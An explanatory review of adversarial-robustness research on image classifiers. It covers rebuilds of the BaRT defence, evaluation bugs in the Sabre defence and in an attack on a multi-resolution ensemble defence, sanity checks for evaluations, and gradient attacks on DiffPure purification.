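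The designers tested the defence with adaptive attacks, avoiding the common mistake of using only static ones. They ran PGD with EOT, using up to 40 random draws per step. For BPDA, they trained a separate network to imitate each transformation. Together, the attacks took almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA multi-processor server.

The designers also tested a longer attack. With five transformations, increasing PGD from 40 steps to 520 lowered accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%. With ten transformations, successive gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions. Their average absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.016, compared with 0.283 for the undefended network. The designers concluded that no single perturbation could work against so many different chains of transformations.

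There is another way to read that number. Suppose each computed gradient is the true gradient $g$ plus independent noise with total variance $s^2$, and that $g$ barely changes from one step to the next. The similarity between two successive gradients is then roughly

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + s^2}$$

A value of 0.016 would mean that the noise has about 60 times the power of the signal. In that case, there might well be a damaging perturbation that the attack couldn't find. The original experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

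### The version for small images

In 2019 the designers hoped to release their full source code. Three years later Sitawarin and colleagues wrote that the designers had been very helpful with details but could not make the official code or weights public. Others have only a short description of each transformation with a snippet of Python code, and the two don't always match. For one of the colour-space shifts, the description allows changes of up to 0.25 while the code allows 0.05. The team more likely ran the version in the code, but a rebuilder has to guess.

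*Beware the Black-Box* rebuilt BaRT as one of nine defences, for CIFAR-10 and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The snippets were written for a version of scikit-image, a Python image-processing library, that clashed with the team's other software, so the team used a newer one. The newer version removed some of the randomness from the denoising step and made certain chains occasionally return images with values that weren't numbers. BaRT's designers confirmed that their own code failed on newer versions. The rebuilt defence draws a fresh chain whenever a chain returns such an image. With five transformations, this happened 47 times over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images (0.094%), which is too rare to have mattered.

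The change of dataset mattered much more. Fashion-MNIST images have no colour, so that version leaves out the colour-space and greyscale groups and has eight groups instead of ten. The original settings are also meant for photographs 224 pixels wide, and a crop of up to 50 pixels from each edge is too large for CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels wide. The team didn't mention the crop in its written list of changes, though it did publish its code.

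The team rebuilding the defence also had to change the training procedure. The designers had fine-tuned a trained network for 50 passes through the transformed data. On CIFAR-10, this gave 98.9% accuracy on training images but only 62.7% on test images. Training from scratch on transformed images raised test accuracy to 70.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.8% to 80.4% on Fashion-MNIST, so the team used that instead. This favoured the defence but made the rebuild less faithful to the original.

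The attacks were black-box and relied on a substitute network. In the simpler version, the attacker trains the substitute on the same data as the defence. In the adaptive version, the attacker trains it on the labels that the defence assigns to the training images, so that it copies the defence's behaviour. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the simpler version, using an untargeted iterative attack with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones. The last column is the accuracy under attack divided by the clean accuracy.

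| Transformations per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.8% | 38.4% | 41% |
| 1 | 85.7% | 47.3% | 55% |
| 4 | 75.1% | 44.5% | 59% |
| 7 | 61.1% | 37.5% | 61% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 36.5% | 75% |

Longer chains stopped a larger share of the attacks, but they caused so many errors on clean images that a single transformation gave the best accuracy under attack, and seven or ten gave slightly worse accuracy than no defence. But on ImageNet, going from five transformations to ten had more than doubled the accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy. A 32-pixel image probably has too little detail to stay recognisable after ten distortions. *Beware the Black-Box* concludes that designers may have to choose the transformations separately for each dataset.

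BaRT did better against the adaptive attacker. When the attacker had all the training data, every version of BaRT was at least 12 points more accurate than the undefended CIFAR-10 network. On Fashion-MNIST, BaRT was one of two defences out of nine to gain more than 25 points. However, using six transformations lowered clean accuracy by 15 points, and using eight worked no better than using four or six. Against a weak attacker with 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, BaRT with ten transformations was 32.5 points less accurate than the undefended network.

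A black-box test on small images can neither confirm nor refute the original 36% claim, which was about white-box attacks on large photographs.

### Why an imitation of a crop gives bad gradients

Sitawarin and colleagues came closer to the original. They used ImageNette, the ten-class subset of ImageNet, with full-sized photographs, a ResNet-50 and ten transformations per image. They left out a content-aware resizing method because its algorithm is patented, wavelet denoising because the published code is incomplete, and another denoising method because it was too slow. Their list of transformations has 25 entries if each type of noise is counted separately, but they report 26 in their results table.

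They then ran the same attack several times and changed only the way it computed gradients through the transformations. The attack was PGD with EOT, using 40 steps and a budget of 16/255. The second column of results is for a variant of the defence that uses only differentiable transformations.

| How the attack computed gradients | All transformations | Differentiable only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
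| Learned imitations for most, identity for a few | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for all | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible, learned imitations elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact for all | – | 26.1% |

The attack was weakest when it used learned imitations of the transformations, which was the designers' own method. Treating the transformations as if they did nothing worked better, and using exact gradients worked better still. Many of BaRT's transformations are differentiable, so the attack did not need to approximate them. When it used their exact gradients, the few transformations without usable derivatives made little difference to the defence, which kept 25.2% accuracy with them and 26.1% without them.

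No amount of training would let the imitating network reproduce BaRT's crop. The network has five layers in which each output pixel depends on a 5×5 patch of the layer before, and one with a 3×3 patch, so a pixel in the final output can depend only on input pixels within $5\times2+1 = 11$ positions. The crop cuts 10 to 50 pixels from each edge and stretches what is left, which usually moves the content near the new edges much further than 11 pixels.

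Sitawarin and colleagues also suggest three problems that are less specific to cropping. Training may have stopped at a poor approximation. The imitations were trained on clean images, but during an attack they receive images already distorted by earlier transformations. Because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all ten steps, one bad imitation can spoil the whole gradient.

Every imitation had a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, but that threshold is loose. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the attacker's whole budget of 0.063. A network can also match a transformation's output closely and still have quite different derivatives, and the attack uses only the derivatives.

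### Tuning the defence, then attacking it properly

BaRT's designers had set the ranges by eye, so a defender could say that a better-chosen barrage would have held. Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build that stronger barrage before attacking it. They assembled a pool of 33 transformations and replaced the rounding inside steps such as JPEG with a smooth approximation:

$$\lfloor x \rceil + (x - \lfloor x \rceil)^3$$

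where $\lfloor x \rceil$ is $x$ rounded to the nearest whole number. Unlike with BPDA, the defence itself uses the smooth version, so the attacker has exact gradients and only randomness stands in the way. This makes the experiment cleaner, but it also makes the defence a different one from BaRT.

The rebuild used Bayesian optimisation to find good settings. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next settings. For each transformation, the search adjusted either its strength or the chance of applying it. Each trial trained a network on a fifth of the ImageNette training images and attacked 200 images with 100 steps of PGD. One search ran up to 160 trials and took about two days on two graphics processors. The final ImageNette defence draws 14 transformations for each image from the 18 types that remained after several searches.

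The search used a short attack because a full one would have taken far too long. It may therefore have favoured settings that slow an attack down over settings that remove adversarial examples.

Their new attack repeats the following loop:

1. Choose one random sequence of transformations, then draw ten different sets of strengths for it.
2. Run all ten versions of the image through the network and average the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities.
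3. Compute the gradient of the highest wrong score minus the correct one, and keep only its sign for each pixel.
4. Add the signs to six running totals, each of which forgets earlier steps at a different rate.
5. Move the image in the average direction of the six totals and bring it back within the budget.

Most of these changes make the gradient less noisy. The usual EOT attack computes a loss for each draw separately and averages the losses. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability $p_y$ that the network gives the correct class, and its derivative with respect to the correct class's logit is $-(1-p_y)$. A draw on which the network is 99% sure of the right answer therefore gets a weight of 0.01, and a draw on which it is 20% sure gets 0.8. The few draws that are already going the attacker's way dominate the average. In the new loss every draw counts equally:

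$$\max_{j \ne y} F_j - F_y, \qquad F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(t_i(x+\delta))$$

Keeping one sequence of transformations for all ten draws in a step, with nothing else changed, lowered accuracy under the ordinary EOT attack from 70.8% to 51.4%, a surprisingly large drop. Each gradient sign is +1 or −1, so signs chosen at random with equal probability would have a variance of 1, and the gap below 1 measures how much the draws agree. The measured variance fell from 0.97 to 0.94, which doubled that gap from 0.03 to 0.06. Each step favours the sequence it uses, but the next step uses another, so the bias can average out.

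The new attack also uses a technique developed to make perturbations transfer between networks. A ResNet contains shortcuts that let a signal skip some of its layers. The attack halves the gradients that come through the layers these shortcuts bypass, which gives the gradients through the shortcuts more relative weight.

| Attack | ImageNette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
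| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Usual EOT attack | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On ImageNette, the same defence's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 6.3% with the same weights and budget. No single improvement to the attack was enough to cause this drop. The new way of combining momentum left accuracy at 23% without the new loss, and the new loss with the reweighted shortcuts left it at 51% without momentum.

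The ordinary EOT attack stalled more than 60 points above the accuracy that a better attack reached, but an evaluator using only the ordinary attack would have seen few signs of this in the usual convergence checks. Going from 200 steps to 800 lowered accuracy only from 73.4% to 71.7%, and raising the number of draws from 5 to 20 didn't lower it at all. BaRT's designers saw much the same pattern when 520 steps did little better than 40, and it now looks a good deal more likely that noise, or the poor imitations, had stalled their attack too.

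On CIFAR-10 the new attack gained only 3.9 points over the ordinary one, so the ordinary attack had already found most of the defence's weaknesses. The defence appears to retain some robustness there, but two kinds of adversarially trained network with about the same clean accuracy kept 45.3% and 46.9% accuracy under attack. On ImageNette those networks kept 37.1% and 33.2%, and one of them nearly matched the barrage's clean accuracy.

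Combining the barrage with adversarial training gave worse results than adversarial training alone, with accuracy under attack of 8.7% on ImageNette and 41.3% on CIFAR-10. Sitawarin and colleagues blame the attack used in training, which ran for 50 steps, while their full attack needs more than a thousand before accuracy stops falling. They didn't have the resources to train with attacks of that length, so the result doesn't rule out the combination.

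They also tested each group of transformations alone, with a shorter attack of 200 steps. Accuracy was 8.4% with noise, 3.6% with compression, 0.8% with geometric changes such as cropping, and 0% with each of the other four groups. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 6.3%, since a longer attack would probably reduce them. Still, they offer little support for the idea that many weak defences combine into a strong one.

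### AutoAttack and the single lucky draw

On ImageNette, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by less than 4 points, far less than the ordinary EOT attack. This looks odd because researchers trust AutoAttack for catching many defences whose scores come from gradient masking.

Early stopping is one reason the attack can fail when its images are classified again. Suppose the defence labels an image correctly on 95% of its random draws. An attack that checks for success 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error, and it stops at the first one, when it has hardly changed the image. When the evaluator classifies that image again under new draws, the defence still gets it right 95% of the time.

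An image misclassified on 5% of random draws scores 0 if the evaluator counts any error during the attack as a failure, but 0.95 if the evaluator averages over new draws. Sitawarin and colleagues report both measures for AutoAttack on ImageNette. When any error counted as a failure, accuracy fell to 82.0% after the first of AutoAttack's four attacks and to 77.3% after the last. Averaging over ten new draws gave 85.5%. About 8 points of AutoAttack's apparent success therefore came from errors that mostly didn't recur.

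A paper that counts an image as misclassified after a single error can't be compared with one that averages over draws, even if both use AutoAttack on the same defence. Both rules are valid, since counting single errors suits an attacker with many tries and averaging suits an attacker with one. Here the choice of rule matters much less than the choice of attack. An image that survives every draw also survives on average, so under the stricter rule the new attack's images would score at most 6.3%, compared with AutoAttack's 77.3%.

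AutoAttack's separate mode for random defences, which uses 20 draws per step and two attacks instead of four, was even weaker. Accuracy was 83.8% when counting single errors and 88.6% when averaging, which is within the margin of error of the clean accuracy. The default attacks may be too short for gradients this noisy. Whatever the reason, high accuracy under AutoAttack is very weak evidence that a random defence works, even if the evaluator has added EOT.

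### What the rebuilds leave open

Nobody has reported an independent attack on the network that scored 36%. *Beware the Black-Box* used different images and attackers. Sitawarin and colleagues used full-sized photographs, but with ten classes instead of 1,000 and without several of the original transformations. The lowest accuracy they reported, 6.3%, was for the tuned and smoothed barrage. They tested their rebuild of BaRT itself only against the 40-step attack with better gradients, which reduced its accuracy to 25.2%. The new attack would presumably have reduced it further.

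So the original figure is neither confirmed nor refuted, but the attack that produced it doesn't deserve much trust. On the rebuild, replacing that kind of attack with exact gradients halved the measured accuracy, and nothing about ImageNet suggests that the imitations of cropping worked better there. Gao and colleagues' attacks succeeded almost every time against fine-tuned networks with up to six of BaRT's transformations, which also suggests that the original figure is too high. The original's true robust accuracy is probably well below 36%, but how far below is unknown.

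NVIDIA compares BaRT to cryptography, where a defence can succeed by making attacks require too much computation rather than by making them impossible. This argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. The new attack does need a lot of computation, more than 10,000 gradients for each image at ten draws per step. But the attacker does this only once for each adversarial image, while the defender spends a few hundred milliseconds on every incoming image, attacked or not. Cryptographers also rely on the computation needed for an attack growing astronomically with key length, and no one has shown anything similar for the length of a chain of transformations.

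Later papers, including *DRIFT*, still use BaRT as a baseline. Unless the designers share their code privately, each of these baselines is another rebuild, and "BaRT with 10 transformations" can mean different things. Its clean accuracy was 65% on ImageNet, 88% on ImageNette and 49% on CIFAR-10. Even on one dataset, the choice between fine-tuning and training from scratch changed clean accuracy by 8 points, and the choice of gradients changed robust accuracy by 27 points. A new defence that beats a BaRT baseline by less than these differences may have beaten only one team's version of BaRT.

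## Coding errors in defences and in their evaluations

BaRT's code is not public, so nobody outside its team can check it for mistakes. When code is public, a reader can sometimes trace a high robustness figure to a single faulty line. This happened with Sabre, a defence presented in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer security conference. Attack code can be just as faulty. Six months after the Sabre case became public, a team that included Carlini and Tramèr, who have broken dozens of defences between them, released an attack with a serious bug.

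### Sabre's design and two impossible results

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) processes each input in two stages. First, a spectral filter that adapts to the input suppresses some of its frequencies. A neural network then reconstructs the input from the remaining frequencies, and the classifier receives only the reconstruction. This process is meant to preserve features that are the same whether or not someone has attacked the input. According to Diallo and Patras, Sabre withstands white-box attackers and works on several types of data besides images.

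Two of the published results could not have been right, as Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, pointed out. One was an accuracy of 92.66% at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Every value in that range lies within 0.5 of mid-grey:

$$\max_{v \in [0,1]} |v - 0.5| = 0.5$$

An attacker with this budget can therefore replace every image with the same plain grey square. The classifier can then do no better than name the most common class every time, which gives 10% accuracy if there are ten equally common classes. The test used MNIST, whose classes are slightly uneven. Of its 10,000 test images, 1,135 show a 1, so no defence can exceed 11.35% accuracy. At 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, an attacker can raise black to 0.3 and lower white to 0.7, which leaves a faint but readable digit.

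*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024), a blog post about the case, gives the accuracy at 0.5 more loosely as "over 60%", which is just as impossible. The post also describes a defence that the same conference accepted a year earlier. Its developers reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when each pixel could change by up to 2.5 on the same scale from 0 to 1, even though a budget of 1 lets the attacker replace the image with any other.

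Sabre's other impossible result was an accuracy of 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst attack can't exceed clean accuracy. Diallo and Patras replied that the defence had removed noise from the inputs and so made them easier to classify. Carlini answered that, if so, an "attack" that returned every image unchanged would have been stronger than the ones in the paper. The defence may really remove noise, but the attacks were still too weak to test its robustness.

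### A wrapper in the wrong place

Carlini found the cause in the evaluation code. The released version wrapped Sabre's whole transformation in BPDA and supplied only the forward function, so the attack presumably treated the transformation as the identity when computing gradients. Sabre's transformation didn't need BPDA because it had usable derivatives, and the wrapper prevented the attack from using them.

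A simplified case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the transformation were a fixed linear filter, $t(x) = Ax$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the filter's output. The two versions of the attack would then compute

$$\text{exact gradient: } A^\top g \qquad\qquad \text{identity stand-in: } g$$

The exact gradient contains only changes that pass through the filter. The stand-in gradient also contains changes in frequencies that the filter removes, so PGD with the stand-in uses part of its perturbation budget on changes that never reach the classifier. The identity is a poor approximation here because filtering and rebuilding an image can change it considerably.

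When Carlini removed the wrapper from that one line and changed nothing else, Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues had found a milder form of the same problem in their reimplementation of the Barrage of Random Transforms, where attacks using exact gradients also worked much better than those using the identity approximation.

### A rounding step that the paper did not describe

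When Carlini reported the bug, Diallo and Patras said that the first release had been incomplete and published a new version. It contained a step, missing from the paper, that rounds pixel values to a number of decimal places $p$. The number depends on the budget $\epsilon$:

$$p = \max\left(\min\left(-\lfloor \log_{10}(1.25\,\epsilon) \rfloor - 1,\; 1\right),\; 0\right)$$

For budgets of 0.08 and above, $p$ is 0 and every pixel becomes pure black or pure white. For smaller budgets, $p$ is 1 and the values round to the nearest tenth.

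On handwritten digits, such rounding can give some real protection. Most pixels in MNIST are almost black or almost white, and a black pixel raised by 0.3 rounds back to black. Only the greyish pixels at the edges of a stroke can flip. Rounding is less effective on small colour photographs such as those in CIFAR-10. With levels 0.1 apart and the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031, the attacker can push about 31% of pixels over a boundary in a given direction if the clean values are spread evenly. Each of those pixels then changes by 0.1, about three times the budget.

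The rounding function's name, `diff_round`, suggests a differentiable approximation, but for most pixels any close approximation of rounding has nearly the same useless gradient as rounding itself. The attack therefore needed BPDA, which the new code didn't apply. The first evaluation had used BPDA where exact gradients were available. When Carlini wrapped the rounding line in BPDA, accuracy fell below baseline levels.

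The formula also requires the attacker's budget, which a real defender would have to guess. If an evaluator enters the true budget for every test, a plot of accuracy against $\epsilon$ shows the results of two different defences, one on each side of 0.08. The code also skips the rounding if the budget is zero. If someone measured clean accuracy with that setting, the clean images would have gone through a different defence from the attacked ones. This could make accuracy higher under attack than without one, although it isn't clear that it happened here.

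It isn't clear whether the original experiments included the rounding. According to Carlini, the authors gave conflicting accounts of whether they had used discretisation, which here means the rounding. If they did use it, the paper left out a component without which the defence fails completely, and nobody could have reimplemented it faithfully from the text. If they didn't, the published figures came from the version with the misplaced wrapper, and the rounding is a new defence that had never been peer reviewed.

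### The later versions

After seeing the second attack, Diallo and Patras said the rounding needed a further adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks to ask for code or a description, then asked the conference's programme chairs for help, without success. He published his critique on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference.

New code arrived later that month, with about 300 lines of changes that the paper also didn't document. This time Carlini disabled one line while generating the adversarial examples, and accuracy went back to 0%. An attacker can often leave out a component that blocks the gradient but hardly changes the classifier's input, craft the perturbation on the simpler model and then use it against the full defence.

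Carlini's critique covers four versions of the code, and the fourth did not reproduce the published result. When he ran it unmodified, accuracy under PGD was 100%, whereas the paper reports 93%. The higher figure is a warning sign, because it means PGD found no adversarial examples, which is a symptom of gradient masking. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless the test was tiny, since a defence that is right 93% of the time would classify 100 images without a mistake less than once in a thousand attempts. The fourth version was probably not the program that produced the published figure.

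It is hard to say what would count as a reproduction of Sabre, because no version of the code is known to have produced the paper's tables and the paper's description doesn't match the versions after the first.

### What Sabre's authors said in reply

Part of the authors' case is reasonable, because researchers often tidy their code before publishing it and lose pieces in the process. Carlini accepts that released code may have bugs for this reason, but he objects that the new versions added components rather than only correcting mistakes.

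Diallo and Patras answered that the missing details weren't fundamental to the method and that a conference paper has limited space. Carlini replied that the details can't be unimportant if they are what stops his attack. The argument about space is also rather weak, since Diallo and Patras had 19 pages in the proceedings and the rounding rule fits on one line.

Their published response, which Carlini's critique reproduces, also defines what they mean by an adaptive attack and states their threat model. Such definitions can matter, as they did for the gray-box claims of Guo and colleagues, and the original evaluation was adaptive in name because it used BPDA. But no definition justifies the figure at a budget of 0.5, because an attacker can send a grey square without gradients, access to the network or knowledge of Sabre. This attack is valid under any threat model that allows a perturbation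 of that size.

Neither the conference nor the authors appear to have since published a correction to the paper. Carlini last revised his critique on 1 July 2024.

### A defence that reads the image at several resolutions

Later in 2024 the roles were reversed, and the developer of a defence found the bug in an attack. The defence came from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. It replaces a single image with a stack of noisy copies at different resolutions. For each resolution $d_i$, it works like this:

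1. Shrink the image to $d_i \times d_i$ pixels.
2. Add random noise to the small image.
3. Enlarge the result to the original size.
4. Add random noise again.

In symbols, the $i$-th copy is

$$x_i = \mathrm{up}\left(\mathrm{down}(x, d_i) + n_1\right) + n_2$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are fresh Gaussian noise. The code also applies random jitter and shifts in contrast and colour. The network then processes the whole stack in one pass. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so a fine pattern that fools the network at full size tends to disappear from the smaller copies. An attacker has to find a change that works at several scales at once.

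The defence also takes a prediction from many of the network's layers, not just from the last, and combines them by a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest class score from all that layer's scores, then subtracts from each class the highest score that any layer gave it. Finally, it takes the $k$-th highest remaining score for each class, with $k=3$ in the released code. An invented example with three layers, two classes and $k=2$ shows the point of this:

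| Layer | Cat, raw score | Dog, raw score | Cat, normalised | Dog, normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| C (fooled by the attack) | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 4.7 | | |
| CrossMax, second highest | | | 0 | −2 |

A plain average says "dog", because the one fooled layer is so confident. CrossMax says "cat", because no single layer can outvote the others.

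CrossMax also hides most of the gradient from the evaluator. In the example, dog's final score of −2 comes from layer A alone, and the subtraction fixes cat's score at 0. The attacker therefore gets a gradient for layer A but none for layer B, whereas averaging would give a gradient for all three layers. Once A changes enough, the ranking shifts and another layer supplies the score.

### The bug in the attack

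Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported in November 2024 that an adaptive attack had reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. Fort tried to reproduce this with his own attack code, which tracked the size of the perturbation, and got inconsistent results. He then read the team's code, which was in a private repository, and found a fault that explained the inconsistency. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes the fault.

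The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within a round, the code correctly kept the perturbation within 8/255 of the starting image. But each round started from the output of the one before, so the limit moved along with the image. Writing $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ rounds, the code enforced only the condition on the left:

$$\|x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)}\|_\infty \le \epsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \|x^{(k)} - x^{(0)}\|_\infty \le k\epsilon$$

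When Fort ran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. One finished image had changed by 83/255, about ten times the budget of 8/255. The full 20 rounds allow a change of up to 160/255.

The argument about grey images applies here as well, because after 16 rounds the permitted change is 128/255, just over half the range. From then on, the attacker could have turned every image grey, and no classifier could have been right more than 10% of the time on CIFAR-10, or 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes. A near-zero result under those conditions gives no information about the defence.

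The attackers handled the mistake well. Zhang confirmed it by email on 10 December 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later. In February 2025 they published a corrected report, in which they thanked Fort for finding the bug and added three co-authors, Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, who had evaluated the same defence independently.

### What the corrected attack found

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and first ran AutoAttack, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan had. The results agreed with those in the defence's public repository. Zhang and colleagues then built their own attack one component at a time, keeping every perturbation within 8/255.

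| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, replayed on the real defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

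Replacing CrossMax with an average during the attack made the largest difference on both datasets. The attacker can do this because the perturbation only has to work on the real defence at the end, which is also why Carlini could disable a line of Sabre. Plain PGD already beat AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps averaged out some of the randomness.

The second attack used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and alone reached 13.8% and 15.9%. The close agreement between two differently built attacks is reassuring after the earlier mistake. Each figure is an average over ten runs on 100 images. The sampling error from so few images is up to about ±7 points, which makes the exact figures uncertain but is too small to explain the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10.

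The bug had therefore exaggerated the defence's robustness. The defence keeps some, as Fort maintained, but far less than AutoAttack had measured. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at almost the same budget.

Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a stronger model that used all 54 layers of its network. He calls the figure preliminary, and his note doesn't include the attack's settings or the number of images. The figure doesn't necessarily contradict the 13.6%, because the models differ. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the larger models behind the original paper's best results because neither those models nor their training code is public.

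Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count against the defence. He showed an audience two attacked images that the model had got wrong and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the model, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. If a perturbation changes what people see, the model's new answer is arguably right. This is a fair point about the perturbation budget, but two selected images and a restricted choice of classes are weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations were interpretable, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, while others were not. Adversarially trained networks are also tested on ambiguous images, so ambiguity can't explain why those networks score so much higher.

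Attacks on robust networks are often human-interpretable, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented this as a side effect of robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that attacks on some weak networks, including ME-Net, are human-interpretable too.

### Checks that would have caught the errors

Most of these errors would have shown up in tests that take minutes.

| Error | Check | Result that reveals it |
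| --- | --- | --- |
| Sabre's 92.66% at a budget of 0.5 | Submit a plain grey image every time | Accuracy of about 10% |
| Sabre's higher accuracy under attack | Include the unchanged image among the attacks | Accuracy no higher than on clean images |
| BPDA around a differentiable transformation | Compare the attack's gradient with measured changes in the loss | The two disagree |
| No BPDA around the rounding | Look at the size of the gradient | Close to zero for most pixels |
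| Released code that doesn't give the published figure | Run the release from scratch before publishing | 100% where the paper has 93% |
| AutoAttack too weak for the multi-resolution defence | Run it on a model with known adversarial examples | It misses many of them |
| Perturbations that grow with each round | Measure the finished images against the originals | Changes far above 8/255 |

To compare the gradient with measured changes, an evaluator picks a random direction $v$ and a small step $h$, fixes the defence's random draws, and checks whether

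$$\frac{L(x+hv) - L(x-hv)}{2h} \approx v^\top g$$

where $L$ is the loss of the full defended model and $g$ is the gradient that the attack uses. For a differentiable transformation, a consistent mismatch means that something has replaced the true gradient. The comparison is less useful for rounding, where the loss moves in jumps and a good BPDA gradient will fail it too.

Zimmermann and colleagues devised the test with known adversarial examples in 2022. The evaluator keeps the defended network but retrains its final layer so that every test input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget. The original attack should then find one for each input. Zhang and colleagues ran this test with the original evaluation code for the multi-resolution defence, and the evaluation passed only 60% of the time. They also plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice around an image and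 found a surface full of spikes. Fixing the random draws made the surface much smoother, and averaging over many draws made it smoother on a large scale, which suggested that EOT was part of the remedy.

This kind of test catches attacks that are too weak. It would have passed the faulty 20-round attack, because a perturbation ten times too large causes errors everywhere. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the adversarial images to disk and scored them with a separate script, which loaded the original defence and the original data. This script shares no variables with the attack, so it can't reuse a starting image that has drifted. It should check the distance only for the final images, because one variant of their APGD attack legitimately searches within three times the permitted budget of 8/255 at first, then twice, and returns to 8/255 for the last 40% of its steps.

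## Diffusion purification and the settings of its tests

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues published in 2022, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Re-evaluations have since lowered its measured accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to about 42%, at the same perturbation budget. Better gradients in the attacks account for most of the drop, but the rules for running and scoring the test can also change the figure by ten percentage points or more.

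### Adding noise and removing it

During training, a diffusion model sees images with varying amounts of random noise and learns to predict the noise. DiffPure uses an existing model of this kind, and leaves the classifier alone:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input, in an amount set by a time $t^*$.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from $t^*$ to 0. At each step it subtracts a little of the noise it predicts and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
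3. Classify the result.

If step $s$ of the noising process adds noise of variance $\beta_s$, the image at time $t^*$ is

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\; z, \qquad \bar\alpha = \prod_{s=1}^{t^*}(1-\beta_s)$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's perturbation and $z$ is standard Gaussian noise. The purifier therefore shrinks the perturbation slightly and buries it. With the usual schedule, in which $\beta_s$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, stopping after 100 steps gives noise with a standard deviation of about 43 units relative to the image, on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker's budget is 8 units.

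The noise is several times larger than the perturbation at any single value, but the perturbation acts on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. As a vector, it can be $8\sqrt{3072} \approx 443$ units long, about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. Hiding it completely would take roughly ten times stronger noise, which would leave nothing of the picture. The choice of $t^*$ is therefore a compromise: if it is too small, the perturbation gets through, and if it is too large, the model generates a convincing picture of something else. At any usable setting, some of the perturbation remains, and the defence works only if the remainder does not mislead the denoiser.

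According to *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, by Du, Hill and Cai, Nie and colleagues reported 89.02% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.64% under attack with a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier, they reported 67.79% on clean images and 40.93% under attack with a budget of 4/255.

### Getting a gradient through a hundred random steps

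Each denoising step runs a large neural network, and the attacker needs the derivative of the whole chain of steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the internal values of every network in the chain until the backward pass. When Du and colleagues tried this on a related purifier that uses 1,500 steps, a graphics processor ran out of memory somewhere beyond 150 steps on a single small image.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards in time and reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them. Solvers take finite steps through both equations, so the reconstructed path differs from the original and the gradient is approximate. Other evaluators shortened the chain of denoising steps, or used BPDA to skip it when computing the gradient.

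Gradient checkpointing avoids the approximation. The attacker runs the purification once and saves only the intermediate images and the random noise from each step. Then, working backwards from the last step, the attacker reruns each step from its saved image, computes that step's derivative, and multiplies it into the running gradient. Each rerun must use the saved noise, because new noise would give the gradient of a different purification. Memory use on the graphics processor stays constant however long the chain is, but the saved images still take up ordinary memory and the computation takes about twice as long. Du and colleagues compared the result with ordinary backpropagation, and the two agreed to about one part in a million or better.

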